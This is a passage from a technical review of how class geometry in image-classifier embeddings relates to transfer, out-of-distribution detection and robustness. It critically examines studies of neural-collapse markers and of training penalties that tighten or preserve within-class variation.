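Here m_j is the number of images in group j, μ_j is the mean of that group, μ is the overall mean and k is the number of classes. The test sets were versions of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. A straight line through the scores explained 97.2% of the variance in error, averaged over three architectures, compared with 91.6% for the network's average confidence. As corruption gets worse, the groups move closer together and the network makes more mistakes.

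Spread within the groups, by contrast, was largely unrelated to error. This suggests that tighter clusters may not help with corrupted images, but the evidence is limited because the groups depend on predicted labels, so a misclassified image adds to the spread of the wrong class.

The dispersion score is suited to ranking test sets for one network but not to ranking different networks, because it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding and halving the head's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score.

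### Comparing finished networks

To compare networks, Chou and colleagues trained five families of architecture, including ResNet and VGG, from scratch on CIFAR-10. They trained 48 networks for each combination of architecture and optimiser, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, and their test accuracy ranged from 88% to 95%. The researchers measured transfer with linear probes on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

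Held-out accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor of transfer. Networks with lower effective dimension and lower utility transferred worse, and this held across architectures, optimisers and both sets of new classes. The participation ratio was also a strong predictor. NC1 was less reliable for predicting differences between networks. Harun and colleagues had related it to transfer mainly across the layers of a single network. The geometry of the training images predicted transfer about as well as that of held-out images, so a researcher would not need to set data aside to compute these markers.

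Low dimension and low utility both went with worse transfer, although a low dimension makes classes easier to separate and low utility makes them harder to separate. Separability alone therefore doesn't explain the poor transfer. Chou and colleagues suggest that the networks had overspecialised. On their reading, a low dimension means that a network relies on a small set of features, and low utility means that it has compressed the variation within classes without making them much easier to separate. Such a network might have discarded details that new classes require. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The pattern must also have a limit, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise poorly. Chou and colleagues restrict their claim to networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

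They then applied the markers to public networks trained on ImageNet. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for each of the 20 architectures they chose, and v2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that the weights with both higher effective dimension and higher utility would transfer better, and made no prediction if either difference was smaller than the combined standard errors. They tested this with linear probes on nine datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases (73%), while choosing the weights with the higher held-out accuracy was right in 37%.

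For example, the v2 weights of one of the RegNets, a family of convolutional networks, raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered effective dimension from 11.1 to 8.6. Probe accuracy fell from 53.9% to 40.6% on cars and from 42.8% to 25.9% on aircraft.

However, the rule's 73% accuracy is only slightly better than the 67% (85 of 126 cases) it would have achieved by always choosing v1. The cases come from only 14 architectures (15 according to the paper's text, but 14 in its table), eight of which are RegNets. The rule chose v1 for all but one of them, a Wide ResNet, for which it correctly chose v2. That architecture accounts for the rule's entire lead of seven cases. On the three vision transformers, the rule was right in only 12 of 27 cases.

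The 37% figure for held-out accuracy appears to cover all 180 combinations of architecture and dataset. In the 126 cases where the rule gave a prediction, choosing the weights with higher held-out accuracy gave the better weights only 40 times. This is good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with worse transfer. It is weaker evidence that the markers can be used to identify the affected networks, because the v2 weights may have transferred poorly for a common reason. For instance, many v2 training recipes used label smoothing, which raised R² and usually lowered transfer in experiments by Kornblith and colleagues.

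The results on pet photographs support the distinction between old and new classes. The v2 weights did better on pets for 11 of the 14 architectures, although they did worse on most other datasets. Kornblith and colleagues found that 25 of the 37 breeds in this dataset correspond directly to ImageNet classes, so the probe is largely relearning the original task.

Chou and colleagues also tried other markers, alone and in pairs, on the ImageNet weights, including NC1, numerical rank and the participation ratio. The accuracy of these markers ranged from 62% to 76%, so some did slightly better than effective dimension and utility. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a penalty should target the GLUE measures rather than one of the other markers.

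On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compressed classes were no longer linked to poor performance, and held-out accuracy was the best predictor, though not for every kind of corruption. This agrees with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found for many shifts. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar split between the two tests in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, where they varied how quickly a network's internal layers learned relative to its head. At the highest settings, probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell sharply, while accuracy on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images did not. A geometric marker that predicts transfer may therefore be a poor predictor of robustness to corruption.

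### Comparing checkpoints of one run

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) found strong correlations between geometry and accuracy on shifted inputs. In their main experiment, they compared checkpoints (copies of a network saved at intervals during training) of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, testing them on newly collected images and on corrupted images of the same ten classes.

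For each class, Hazratian and Zia built a graph that links two embeddings if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. Closer pairs get stronger links. Their main measure is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the links. If three points form a triangle with equal links, the nonzero eigenvalues are 1.5 and 1.5, and the measure is log 2.25, or 0.81. Removing one link changes the eigenvalues to 1 and 2, and the measure falls to log 2, or 0.69. They interpret low values as a sign of simpler, less tangled classes.

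They also measured Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbourhoods of two linked embeddings:

curvature = 1 − W/d

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings along the graph, and W is the average distance that weight must travel to turn one neighbourhood into the other. If the neighbourhoods overlap a lot, W is smaller than d and the curvature is positive.

The rank correlation with OOD accuracy was −0.88 for the graph measure and +0.68 for curvature. (A rank correlation of +1 means that two quantities put the checkpoints in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.) Simpler statistics correlated more strongly with accuracy, at +0.93 for anisotropy, the unevenness of variation across directions, and −0.91 for feature norm, the length of the embeddings. These figures don't support Hazratian and Zia's conclusion that their measures capture structure that norm-based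 measures miss, since the graph measures might add nothing once we know the feature norm.

A more basic problem is that many things change together during training. Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints and OOD accuracy rises at each one. Epoch number (the count of passes through the training data) then has a rank correlation of +1 with accuracy, as does anything else that increases at every checkpoint, such as total electricity used. Hazratian and Zia report neither epoch number nor held-out accuracy as a baseline, so their correlations may largely reflect training progress.

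Their checkpoint-selection test provides little evidence on this question. On the CIFAR shifts, the best checkpoint was the last one listed, from epoch 199, with 89.8% accuracy. The graph measure selected it, but always taking the last checkpoint would have given the same result. Curvature selected epoch 60, where accuracy was only 71.3%.

On Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images from another collection, the best checkpoint came from epoch 40, and the geometric rules selected checkpoints within 0.6 points of its 33.0% accuracy. This looks like better evidence because later checkpoints were not always better. However, the graph measure selected epoch 20 here and epoch 199 in the earlier test. It should have selected the same checkpoint both times if, as Hazratian and Zia describe, they used the same checkpoints and computed the measure only from CIFAR-10 embeddings.

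The paper includes some useful controls. Shuffling the labels or features, or rewiring the graph at random, destroyed or reversed the correlations, while rotating the embeddings largely preserved them. The measures therefore depend on how the classes are organised. But that organisation develops during training, so these controls can't separate its effect from the effect of training progress.

The sign of a correlation can also depend on which part of a training run it covers. Kornblith and colleagues found that R² peaks early and then falls with ordinary cross-entropy, but levels off or keeps rising with the other losses. If accuracy improves throughout a cross-entropy run, it will correlate positively with R² at first and negatively later. Chou, Le and colleagues followed a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and found that its geometry went through at least four stages, even though training and test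 accuracy levelled off quickly. First each class contracted, then the classes became more aligned, then they moved apart, and finally the arrangement settled.

A fairer test would compare checkpoints from the same epoch of different runs, or check whether adding geometry improves a prediction that already uses epoch number and held-out accuracy. Epoch number can't confound the CIFAR-10 experiment of Chou and colleagues, because every network trained for 200 epochs. But the networks differ in learning rate and weight decay, either of which could affect both geometry and transfer.

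### From prediction to intervention

A marker can predict behaviour without causing it. Suppose a high learning rate lowers effective dimension and separately harms transfer. Effective dimension would then predict transfer well, but a penalty that raised it directly would not improve transfer.

Changing the embeddings and compensating in the head can alter a marker while leaving every prediction the same. In the example with two Gaussian classes, adding the first coordinate of every embedding to its second moves the class means to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Part of the large variation in the second coordinate now lies along the line between the means, so NC1 rises from 0.125 to 0.625.

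An intervention can also produce embeddings unlike any in the original comparison. For example, if a class has variances of 8, 1 and 1, adding independent noise with a variance of 10 in each direction changes them to 18, 11 and 11 and raises the participation ratio from 1.5 to 2.8. Among trained networks, a higher participation ratio was associated with better transfer, but here the increase comes from noise that makes the embeddings less informative.

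Hazratian and Zia acknowledge this limit, calling their analysis diagnostic rather than causal. Chou and colleagues also acknowledge it, comparing their markers to blood pressure and cholesterol and leaving interventions such as geometry-aware regularisation to future work. To show that geometry itself matters, researchers have to change it deliberately, ideally by applying the same penalty at several strengths, and check whether the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data changes with it.

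## Training penalties that tighten and separate classes

Training with a loss that pulls each class's embeddings together or pushes the classes apart changes embedding geometry directly. Such losses usually preserve held-out accuracy or raise it slightly. They tend to make frozen embeddings worse for new classes, and their effect on out-of-distribution detection depends on how the detector uses the embedding.

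### How each loss moves an embedding

Ordinary cross-entropy affects an embedding only through the logits. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − t_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and t_k is the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Since p_k never reaches 1 for the correct class, a wider gap between the correct logit and the rest always lowers the loss. Training can widen the gap by making embeddings longer, which doesn't bring the members of a class closer together.

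Centre loss pulls an embedding z towards its class centre c with strength λ(c − z). The pull acts in all directions, including those in the head's null space, where cross-entropy has no effect. Centre loss therefore removes variation that doesn't affect predictions for the original classes but that a probe for new classes might need.

Label smoothing changes the targets instead. With C classes and a smoothing strength ε, the correct class gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/C and every other class gets ε/C. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by

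log(1 + C(1 − ε)/ε)

For ten classes and ε = 0.1, this gap is log 91, or about 4.5. The loss widens smaller gaps and narrows larger ones, so all examples of a class tend towards the same logits.

Cosine softmax replaces the usual logit with

cos(w_k, z)/τ + b_k

where w_k is the head's row of weights for class k and τ is a constant called the temperature. Lengthening z no longer helps, so training has to turn it towards the right row. Any part of z that lies in the null space shrinks all the cosines, so this loss discourages variation there too.

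A higher temperature produces tighter classes because z has to turn further toward its own class's row before the loss becomes small. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and z has a cosine of 0.3 with its own class's row and 0 with all the others. At τ = 0.01, the correct logit is 30 higher than the others, so the loss is practically zero and there is almost no gradient to turn z further. At τ = 0.08, the difference is only 3.75, which gives the correct class a probability of about 4% and a loss of 3.2. Increasing the cosine to 1 would reduce that loss to 0.004.

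Logit normalisation divides the vector of logits by its length and by τ before the softmax, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change the loss. Unlike cosine softmax, it does not directly affect variation in the null space, because that variation does not change the logits.

A designer can also scale only the embedding to length 1 and leave the head free, so that the logits are Wz/‖z‖ + b. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) normalises both the embedding and the head's rows, then multiplies the result by a scale factor γ = 1/τ. In this setting, cross-entropy loss is provably lowest when the classes are fully collapsed, so temperature affects how close training gets to collapse in the time available. With γ = 64 (τ of about 0.016), the networks classified every training image correctly,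 but the classes remained comparatively loose. With γ = 0.1, the classes were somewhat tighter, but classification was very poor. Moderate values of γ gave the best results for both tightness and accuracy.

Hyperspherical prototype losses also use embeddings of length 1, but they replace the head's rows with prototypes. The prototype μ_k is a running average of the embeddings of class k, rescaled to length 1. CIDER, a training method for OOD detection, combines two terms of this kind. For an embedding z of class y, one term is

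−log[exp(μ_y·z/τ) / Σ_k exp(μ_k·z/τ)]

which pulls z towards its own prototype, much as cosine softmax would. The other is the average over classes i of

log[Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ) / (C − 1)]

which falls as the prototypes move apart. It is lowest when they form the simplex frame found in neural collapse.

With a fixed simplex head, the designer sets the head's rows to that frame, and training changes only the layers that compute the embeddings. The network can no longer halve its embeddings and double the head's weights to compensate. The frame also makes all classes equally different, so a cat is as far from a dog as from a lorry. The fixed head sets target directions for the class means but does not by itself limit the spread around them, since with ordinary logits the embeddings can still vary in the head's null space.

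### Higher accuracy, worse transfer

Kornblith and colleagues measured how these losses affect transfer. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then fitted linear probes to the frozen embeddings on eight other datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent for six of the losses. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error compares the logits with fixed targets.

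| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation R² | Probe on cars | Probe on pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.52 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered linear-probe accuracy on cars by 23.6 points. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no weights to train, also did worse on cars (19.0% against 28.9%), so the drop is not specific to linear probes. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average probe accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

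The nine losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so the temperature experiment, in which Kornblith and colleagues kept cosine softmax and changed only τ, is better evidence. Between τ = 0.04 and τ = 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%, while R² rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and transfer to cars, measured by probe accuracy, fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. At τ = 0.01, R² was only 0.24 and probe accuracy on cars was 62.9%, higher than with ordinary cross-entropy, but ImageNet accuracy was only 74.9%.

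Tight classes helped when the classes stayed the same. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet heads and trained new ones on 40,000 held-out ImageNet images. Networks with greater class separation did substantially better, and those trained with ordinary cross-entropy did worst. The researchers conclude that embeddings with greater separation are overfitted to the training classes rather than the training images.

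The drop in accuracy on a new task largely disappears if the user fine-tunes the whole network on that task. Average accuracy after fine-tuning was 86.2% for ordinary cross-entropy and 85.1% for cosine softmax, over three pretrained networks per loss. About three-quarters of the remaining gap comes from one dataset, the scene collection SUN397, where the scores were 63.4% and 56.9%. In a comparison of layers, the choice of loss made a consistent difference only in the last third of the network. Fine-tuning changes these late layers substantially anyway, which may explain why it helps so much.

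Accuracy on shifted images of the original classes also varied much less between losses than probe accuracy did. Chou and colleagues later found a similar difference between the two tests among networks trained with one kind of loss, so the link between tight classes and poor transfer isn't limited to unusual losses.

Two studies of learning from a few examples, both cited by Kornblith and colleagues, qualify the result. One improved accuracy by increasing class separation, and the other by reducing it. Kornblith and colleagues also expect the trade-off to weaken for networks pretrained on much larger datasets, whose many classes may overlap with those of later tasks. Li and colleagues measure the quality of embeddings by how compact and well separated the classes are. By that measure, cosine softmax at a high temperature improves the embeddings, although it makes them much worse for classifying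 cars.

### The case for tight clusters in OOD detection

Unlike a probe, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector needs unfamiliar images to fall outside the regions that familiar classes occupy, and smaller regions leave more room for them. Haas, Yolland and Rabus reported in 2022 that scaling embeddings to length 1 improves OOD detection and leads to earlier neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class converge to a single point.

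More recently, *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) reran several methods three times each on the OpenOOD benchmark with ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and other small photographs as the foreign data. With a detector based on the distance from an image's embedding to its k-th nearest training embedding, CIDER raised AUROC from 90.6% under ordinary cross-entropy to 91.7% and lowered FPR95 from 34.0% to 27.2%. Logit normalisation did best with the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits), where it raised AUROC from 87.6% to 91.0%.

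These gains do not occur with every detector. Logit normalisation lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC by about a point, to 89.7%. CIDER with the largest softmax probability scored 78.4%, ten points below ordinary training. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, logit normalisation scored 81.0% with the largest softmax probability and 29.7% with energy, far worse than guessing. A likely reason is that energy depends on the overall size of the logits, which the logit normalisation loss ignores, so training does nothing to make that size informative.

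The CIDER result on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret because Abrahao gives two baselines, one below CIDER's score and one above it. CIDER's nearest-neighbour AUROC was 79.2%, while ordinary training for the same 100 epochs scored 77.8% in one comparison and 80.3% in another. CIDER's effect on held-out accuracy is also unclear. It trains without a final linear classifier, and *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) leaves its accuracy blank because the official code has no way to measure it. *BootOOD* does report 86.5% accuracy for logit normalisation on ImageNet-200, practically the same as the 86.4% for ordinary training.

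Abrahao also argues that neural collapse itself improves detection. Running ordinary training on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs instead of 100 raised AUROC from 80.3% to 81.7% with the largest softmax probability and from 80.3% to 81.3% with nearest neighbours. The classes presumably tightened, but longer training also changes many other things, perhaps including held-out accuracy, which Abrahao doesn't report alongside these scores.

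### Why detectors respond differently

Tightening the familiar classes helps a detector only if foreign embeddings don't also move toward the class means. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two directions, and a foreign image lies 3 units from the class mean along the second. A penalty then reduces the class's standard deviation in that direction to 0.1 and moves the foreign image to 0.6 units from the mean.

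The foreign image now looks ordinary by plain distance, because familiar images still vary by about 1 unit in the first direction. Its Mahalanobis distance, which is measured relative to the spread in each direction, has instead grown from 3 standard deviations to 6. If the penalty had moved the image to 0.3 units from the mean, it would still be 3 standard deviations away, and tightening would have made no difference to this detector.

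The covariance of a class's training images can also be misleading, because unseen images of that class may vary more. If the training images have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction and the unseen images have one of 0.1, a typical unseen image lies 10 training standard deviations from the class mean. Raising the detector's threshold can accept such images, but this direction then dominates the score and hides useful differences in the others.

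Detectors based on angles ignore embedding length. If a class mean is at (4, 0) and a foreign embedding is at (1, 0), the angle between them is zero, so the detector scores the foreign image as a perfect match for the class. But the image's logits are a quarter as large as those at the class mean, which makes its softmax probabilities closer to uniform, and a detector that uses length would tell the two embeddings apart.

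None of these scores helps if the network has discarded the relevant detail. For example, a network that doesn't encode the differences between wolves and dogs will place a wolf inside the dog cluster. Losing that detail would also hurt a probe for new classes, so penalties that tighten classes may damage transfer and near-OOD detection for the same reason.

### A contrary result for centre loss

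*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested centre loss directly. The detector takes embeddings from two depths of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, scales them to length 1 and computes a Mahalanobis distance, the largest cosine with a class mean and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. A small network, trained on familiar and foreign examples, combines these into one score. The foreign test sets are SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise.

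Held-out accuracy was 93.40% with centre loss and 93.11% without it. Average AUROC was 93.66% with centre loss and 94.83% without it. Centre loss roughly tripled the ratio of between-class to within-class distance, so the classes were tighter.

The comparison used one random seed, and Ray never repeated the version without centre loss. Five runs with centre loss had an average AUROC of 93.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a best run of 94.48%. The single run without it was 1.7 standard deviations above that average, which is weak evidence of a difference. The evidence is stronger on the CIFAR-100 images, where the run without centre loss scored 90.79% and the five runs with it averaged 89.30%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. A few more runs without centre loss would help show whether this gap is real.

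Ray's preprint has a single author and uses only tiny images. The network that combines the three quantities trains on 5,000 SVHN images and on random noise, so only the CIFAR-100 images test it on an unfamiliar kind of foreign data, though the SVHN test images differ from those used in training. In a run with centre loss, leaving SVHN out of that training stage changed average AUROC only slightly, from 93.66% to 93.77%.

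Ray suggests that centre loss leaves less room between clusters and makes the covariance matrix unreliable. Either could be true, but Ray reports only the combined score. Separate results for distance, angle and entropy would show which of them centre loss harmed. Ray's result is a reason to doubt that tighter classes always help detection, but it is not good evidence that centre loss generally hurts it.

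### Penalties on synthetic outliers

Some recent methods leave the familiar classes mostly alone and act on synthetic outliers, artificial embeddings that stand in for foreign images, so the designer doesn't need to collect real ones. Training on real outliers can also reduce accuracy. In Abrahao's experiments, training on about 30,000 real outlier images raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 94.1% but lowered held-out accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2%.

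Wang and colleagues make synthetic outliers by mixing embeddings from two different classes. If the classes have collapsed to a simplex, an equal mixture lies closer to the global mean than either class does. With ten classes, the cosine between class means is −1/9, and the mixture's distance from the global mean is

√[½(1 − 1/9)] ≈ 0.67

times that of a class mean. BootOOD reinforces this difference. It assigns each mixture a target radius ρ smaller than the usual radius of familiar embeddings, and penalises (distance from global mean − ρ)². A small auxiliary head also learns to predict which of several radii was the target, and another penalty discourages mixtures from pointing along the rows of the main head. After training, the auxiliary head is discarded.

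The table compares BootOOD's held-out accuracy with that of ordinary training and gives its near-OOD AUROC for three detectors. All figures are percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Familiar data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BootOOD | AUROC, largest softmax | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 43.1 |
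| ImageNet-200 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 74.8 |

The method maintains held-out accuracy on all three datasets, but its detection results are less consistent. Embedding length, which the method is meant to control, is the best detection score on CIFAR-10 but does worse than guessing on CIFAR-100. The headline results use the best score for each dataset. Wang and colleagues say they chose it using only familiar validation images, but they don't explain how those images could show which score best separates unfamiliar ones.

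BootOOD also starts from networks that have already had ordinary training and trains them further, so some of the 1.7-point gain in accuracy on CIFAR-100 may come from the extra training. When Wang and colleagues removed only the radius penalties, accuracy fell by 1.3% and AUROC by 4.2%, which suggests that the penalties contribute to both.

Abrahao creates outliers for GEODE by shuffling. Each entry of a synthetic embedding comes from a randomly chosen image in the training batch, so every entry is realistic but the combination is not. The penalty is (‖z‖ − t)², with a target length of

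t = 0.2 · s² · r

where r is the average length of familiar embeddings and s is the outlier's largest cosine with any class mean. If r is 6, an outlier with s = 0.9 has a target of about 1, and one with s = 0.2 has a target of about 0.05. The idea is to shrink outliers without flattening the region near the classes, which nearest-neighbour detectors rely on. Abrahao estimates that most shuffled embeddings have a cosine below 0.2, however, so for most of them the target is hardly different from zero. An optional second term lengthens familiar embeddings that are shorter than r.

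The next table gives near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, in per cent. It includes PFS, an earlier method that trains on real outlier images and pushes their embeddings into the head's null space.

| Training | Held-out accuracy | Largest softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 95.1 to 95.2 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.6 |
| GEODE, outlier term only | 95.1 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.1 |
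| GEODE, both terms | not reported | 90.3 | 92.3 | 89.0 |
| PFS | not reported | 93.8 | 93.7 | 14.4 |

The outlier term alone improves all three scores with little or no loss of accuracy. Adding the second term helps the detectors that use logits but hurts the one that uses distances. As the number of synthetic outliers rose from 0.5% to 100% of the batch size, held-out accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.9%. The softmax AUROC was highest with outliers at 5% of the batch size, and at 100% it was slightly below that of ordinary training. Since 5% is also GEODE's default, the reported gain may partly reflect tuning on the test data.

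The benefit shrinks as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100, GEODE led ordinary training by 0.1 to 0.2 points on each of the three scores after 400 epochs, no more than the usual variation between seeds. After 200 epochs it was behind, with 80.4% against 81.2% using the largest softmax probability, which contradicts Abrahao's statement that GEODE does better at every matched training length. On ImageNet-200, GEODE was about a point worse with both logit-based scores and 0.2 points better with nearest neighbours, even though it trained for more than twice as many epochs. Abrahao attributes this to weaker neural collapse with 200 classes.

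PFS shows how far a softmax detector and a nearest-neighbour detector can disagree about the same network. An embedding in the null space of the classifier's weights gives each class a logit equal to its constant in b, so softmax confidence is low and the softmax detector flags the image as foreign. The nearest-neighbour detector fails, and Abrahao explains why with a theorem. If familiar embeddings have length r and are orthogonal to the null space, an outlier of length q inside it is √(r² + q²) from every one of them, whatever their class.

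The theorem doesn't explain an AUROC of 14.4%, though. A large, constant distance would make foreign images easy to detect, because familiar images usually lie close to training images of their own class. An AUROC this low means foreign images were usually closer to the training embeddings than familiar test images were. In the trained PFS network, about 39% of the squared length of familiar embeddings also lay in the null space. This violates the theorem's assumption, so foreign embeddings could lie close to familiar ones.

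## Training penalties that preserve variation within classes

A network can learn to label photographs as "dog" or "cat" without recording a dog's breed, because every breed gets the same label. But if training maps all dog photographs to a single point, no classifier on the frozen embeddings can later tell beagles from boxers, however many labelled examples it has. Several penalties are meant to keep such detail in the embedding.

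Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, trained convolutional networks on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five classes, and then fitted linear probes for all 100 classes. If the embeddings in each category had collapsed to a single point, including those of test images, the probe could have identified only one class in five, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 20%. After ordinary training it reached 60.7%, so the embeddings kept a good deal of detail that the training task didn't require. Adding a penalty on variance and covariance, described below, raised accuracy to 72.9%. On five subsets of ImageNet with similar hierarchies, the penalty raised accuracy by 4.9 to 9.7 percentage points.

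### A penalty on nearest-neighbour distances

Harun and colleagues compute their penalty on one training batch at a time. They scale each embedding to length 1, which gives z̄, and find its nearest neighbour in the batch, whatever the neighbour's class. They then take the logarithm of each nearest-neighbour distance, average over the N images and change the sign:

penalty = −(1/N) Σ_n log(min_{i≠n} ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖)

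The training loss is cross-entropy plus α times this penalty. If four embeddings have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the penalty is 1.78. Doubling every distance lowers it by ln 2 (0.69), to 1.09. The gradient of −log d has size 1/d, so the penalty pushes hardest on the closest pairs. Centre loss instead pulls hardest on the embeddings farthest from their centres.

As two embeddings converge, the logarithm of their distance goes to minus infinity and the penalty goes to plus infinity. Full collapse would therefore make the penalty infinite in any batch that contains two images of the same class. With 512 images per batch and 100 equally common classes, more than 99% of images share their batch with another image of their class. With 1,000 classes, about 60% of images would be the only one of their class in the batch, and for those images the penalty would push different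 classes apart instead of spreading one class out.

The formula comes from an estimate of differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Harun and colleagues prove that this entropy goes to minus infinity if every class shrinks to a point. The nearest-neighbour estimator goes back to Kozachenko and Leonenko (1987), according to *Entropy-based test for generalized Gaussian distributions* (2020). That paper's version for m dimensions multiplies the mean log distance by m, a factor that Harun and colleagues leave out. In training, this omission only changes the scale of α.

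The penalty depends only on distances, so it doesn't distinguish useful variation from noise. Suppose photographs of a beagle and a boxer have almost the same embedding. The network can move the embeddings apart according to breed or according to the brightness of the photographs, and the penalty falls by the same amount if the resulting distance is the same. Adding random noise to the embeddings would lower the penalty too. Cross-entropy discourages variation that disturbs the logits, but it doesn't favour breed over brightness.

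To test whether the extra variation helps, Harun and colleagues trained a convolutional network, VGG17, on ten ImageNet classes at five penalty strengths. They then probed its embeddings on eight other datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft. They call this transfer test "OOD generalisation". Transfer error is 100% minus probe accuracy.

| Strength α | Held-out accuracy (%) | Mean transfer error (%) |
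|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| 0.1 | 90.2 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 89.8 | 67.9 |
| 0.6 | 88.0 | 65.2 |
| 1.0 | 87.2 | 65.0 |

These networks differ only in the strength of the penalty. The weakest penalty gives more than two-thirds of the transfer benefit and lowers held-out accuracy by 0.6 points, probably three images in a test set of 500. The strongest lowers it by 3.6 points.

### Variance and decorrelation penalties

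Another family of penalties comes from self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels, often by giving two altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. A network could satisfy that demand by giving every image the same embedding. *VICReg* (2021) adds two terms to prevent this, and Zhu and colleagues add the same two terms to ordinary supervised training, under the name VCReg:

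variance term = (1/D) Σ_j max(0, 1 − s_j)

covariance term = Σ_{j≠k} C_jk² / (D(D − 1))

Here D is the number of entries in the embedding, s_j is the standard deviation of entry j across the batch, and C is the covariance matrix. The variance term penalizes entries whose standard deviation is below 1, and the covariance term penalizes entries that vary together. Suppose an embedding has two entries with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 and a covariance of 0.6. The variance term is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, since only the first entry falls short of 1, and the covariance term is 0.36.

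The weights on these terms don't carry over from one paper to another. *VICReg* and *Radial-VCReg* (2026), which proposes a newer variant, both divide the covariance sum by D, the number of entries in an embedding. With 2,048 entries, this makes the same weight 2,047 times as strong as dividing by D(D − 1) would.

Barlow Twins, a related self-supervised method, pushes the correlation between matching entries of the two copies' embeddings towards 1 and all other correlations between their entries towards 0. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that the diagonal term in Barlow Twins encourages agreement between copies, whereas VICReg's variance term is computed on one copy at a time and only prevents collapse. That makes the VICReg terms easy to add to a supervised network, which processes one copy of each image.

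Neither term uses class labels, and both can sometimes be zero even when the network has fully collapsed. For example, four equally common classes could have their means at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with every image exactly at its class mean. Each entry then has a standard deviation of 1 and the covariance is zero, so both terms are zero, while the nearest-neighbour penalty is infinite. In general, K collapsed classes vary in at most K − 1 directions, so the two terms can't both be zero if the embedding has K or more entries. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they therefore rule out full collapse for ResNet-50, whose embeddings have 2,048 entries, but not for ResNet-18, whose embeddings have 512.

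Adding VCReg to supervised training on ImageNet raised average probe accuracy over eight datasets from 62.3% to 68.0% for ResNet-50, from 72.4% to 73.4% for a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and from 64.2% to 65.2% for a vision transformer. The car, aircraft and flower datasets accounted for more than four-fifths of the ResNet-50 gain. In the ConvNeXt, the ratio of within-class variance to the squared distance between class means doubled from 0.28 to 0.56.

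Part of the ResNet-50 gain may come from scale rather than added information. The variance term enlarges entries that hardly vary, and a probe with a fixed training schedule can learn faster from large entries. The plain ResNet-50 scored 43.6% on cars and the VCReg version 54.1%, whereas Kornblith and colleagues got 60.3% from ordinary cross-entropy with their own probing procedure. Giving every entry the same variance before fitting both probes would show how much of the gain remains.

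Zhu and colleagues leave ImageNet accuracy out of their main table for these supervised networks, and say only that such penalties bring modest improvements on the original task. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, VCReg raised accuracy from 69.6% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.4% to 40.4% on CIFAR-100. When they added it to SimCLR, a self-supervised method, ImageNet probe accuracy fell from 67.2% to 67.1%, while average transfer performance rose by 1.5 points.

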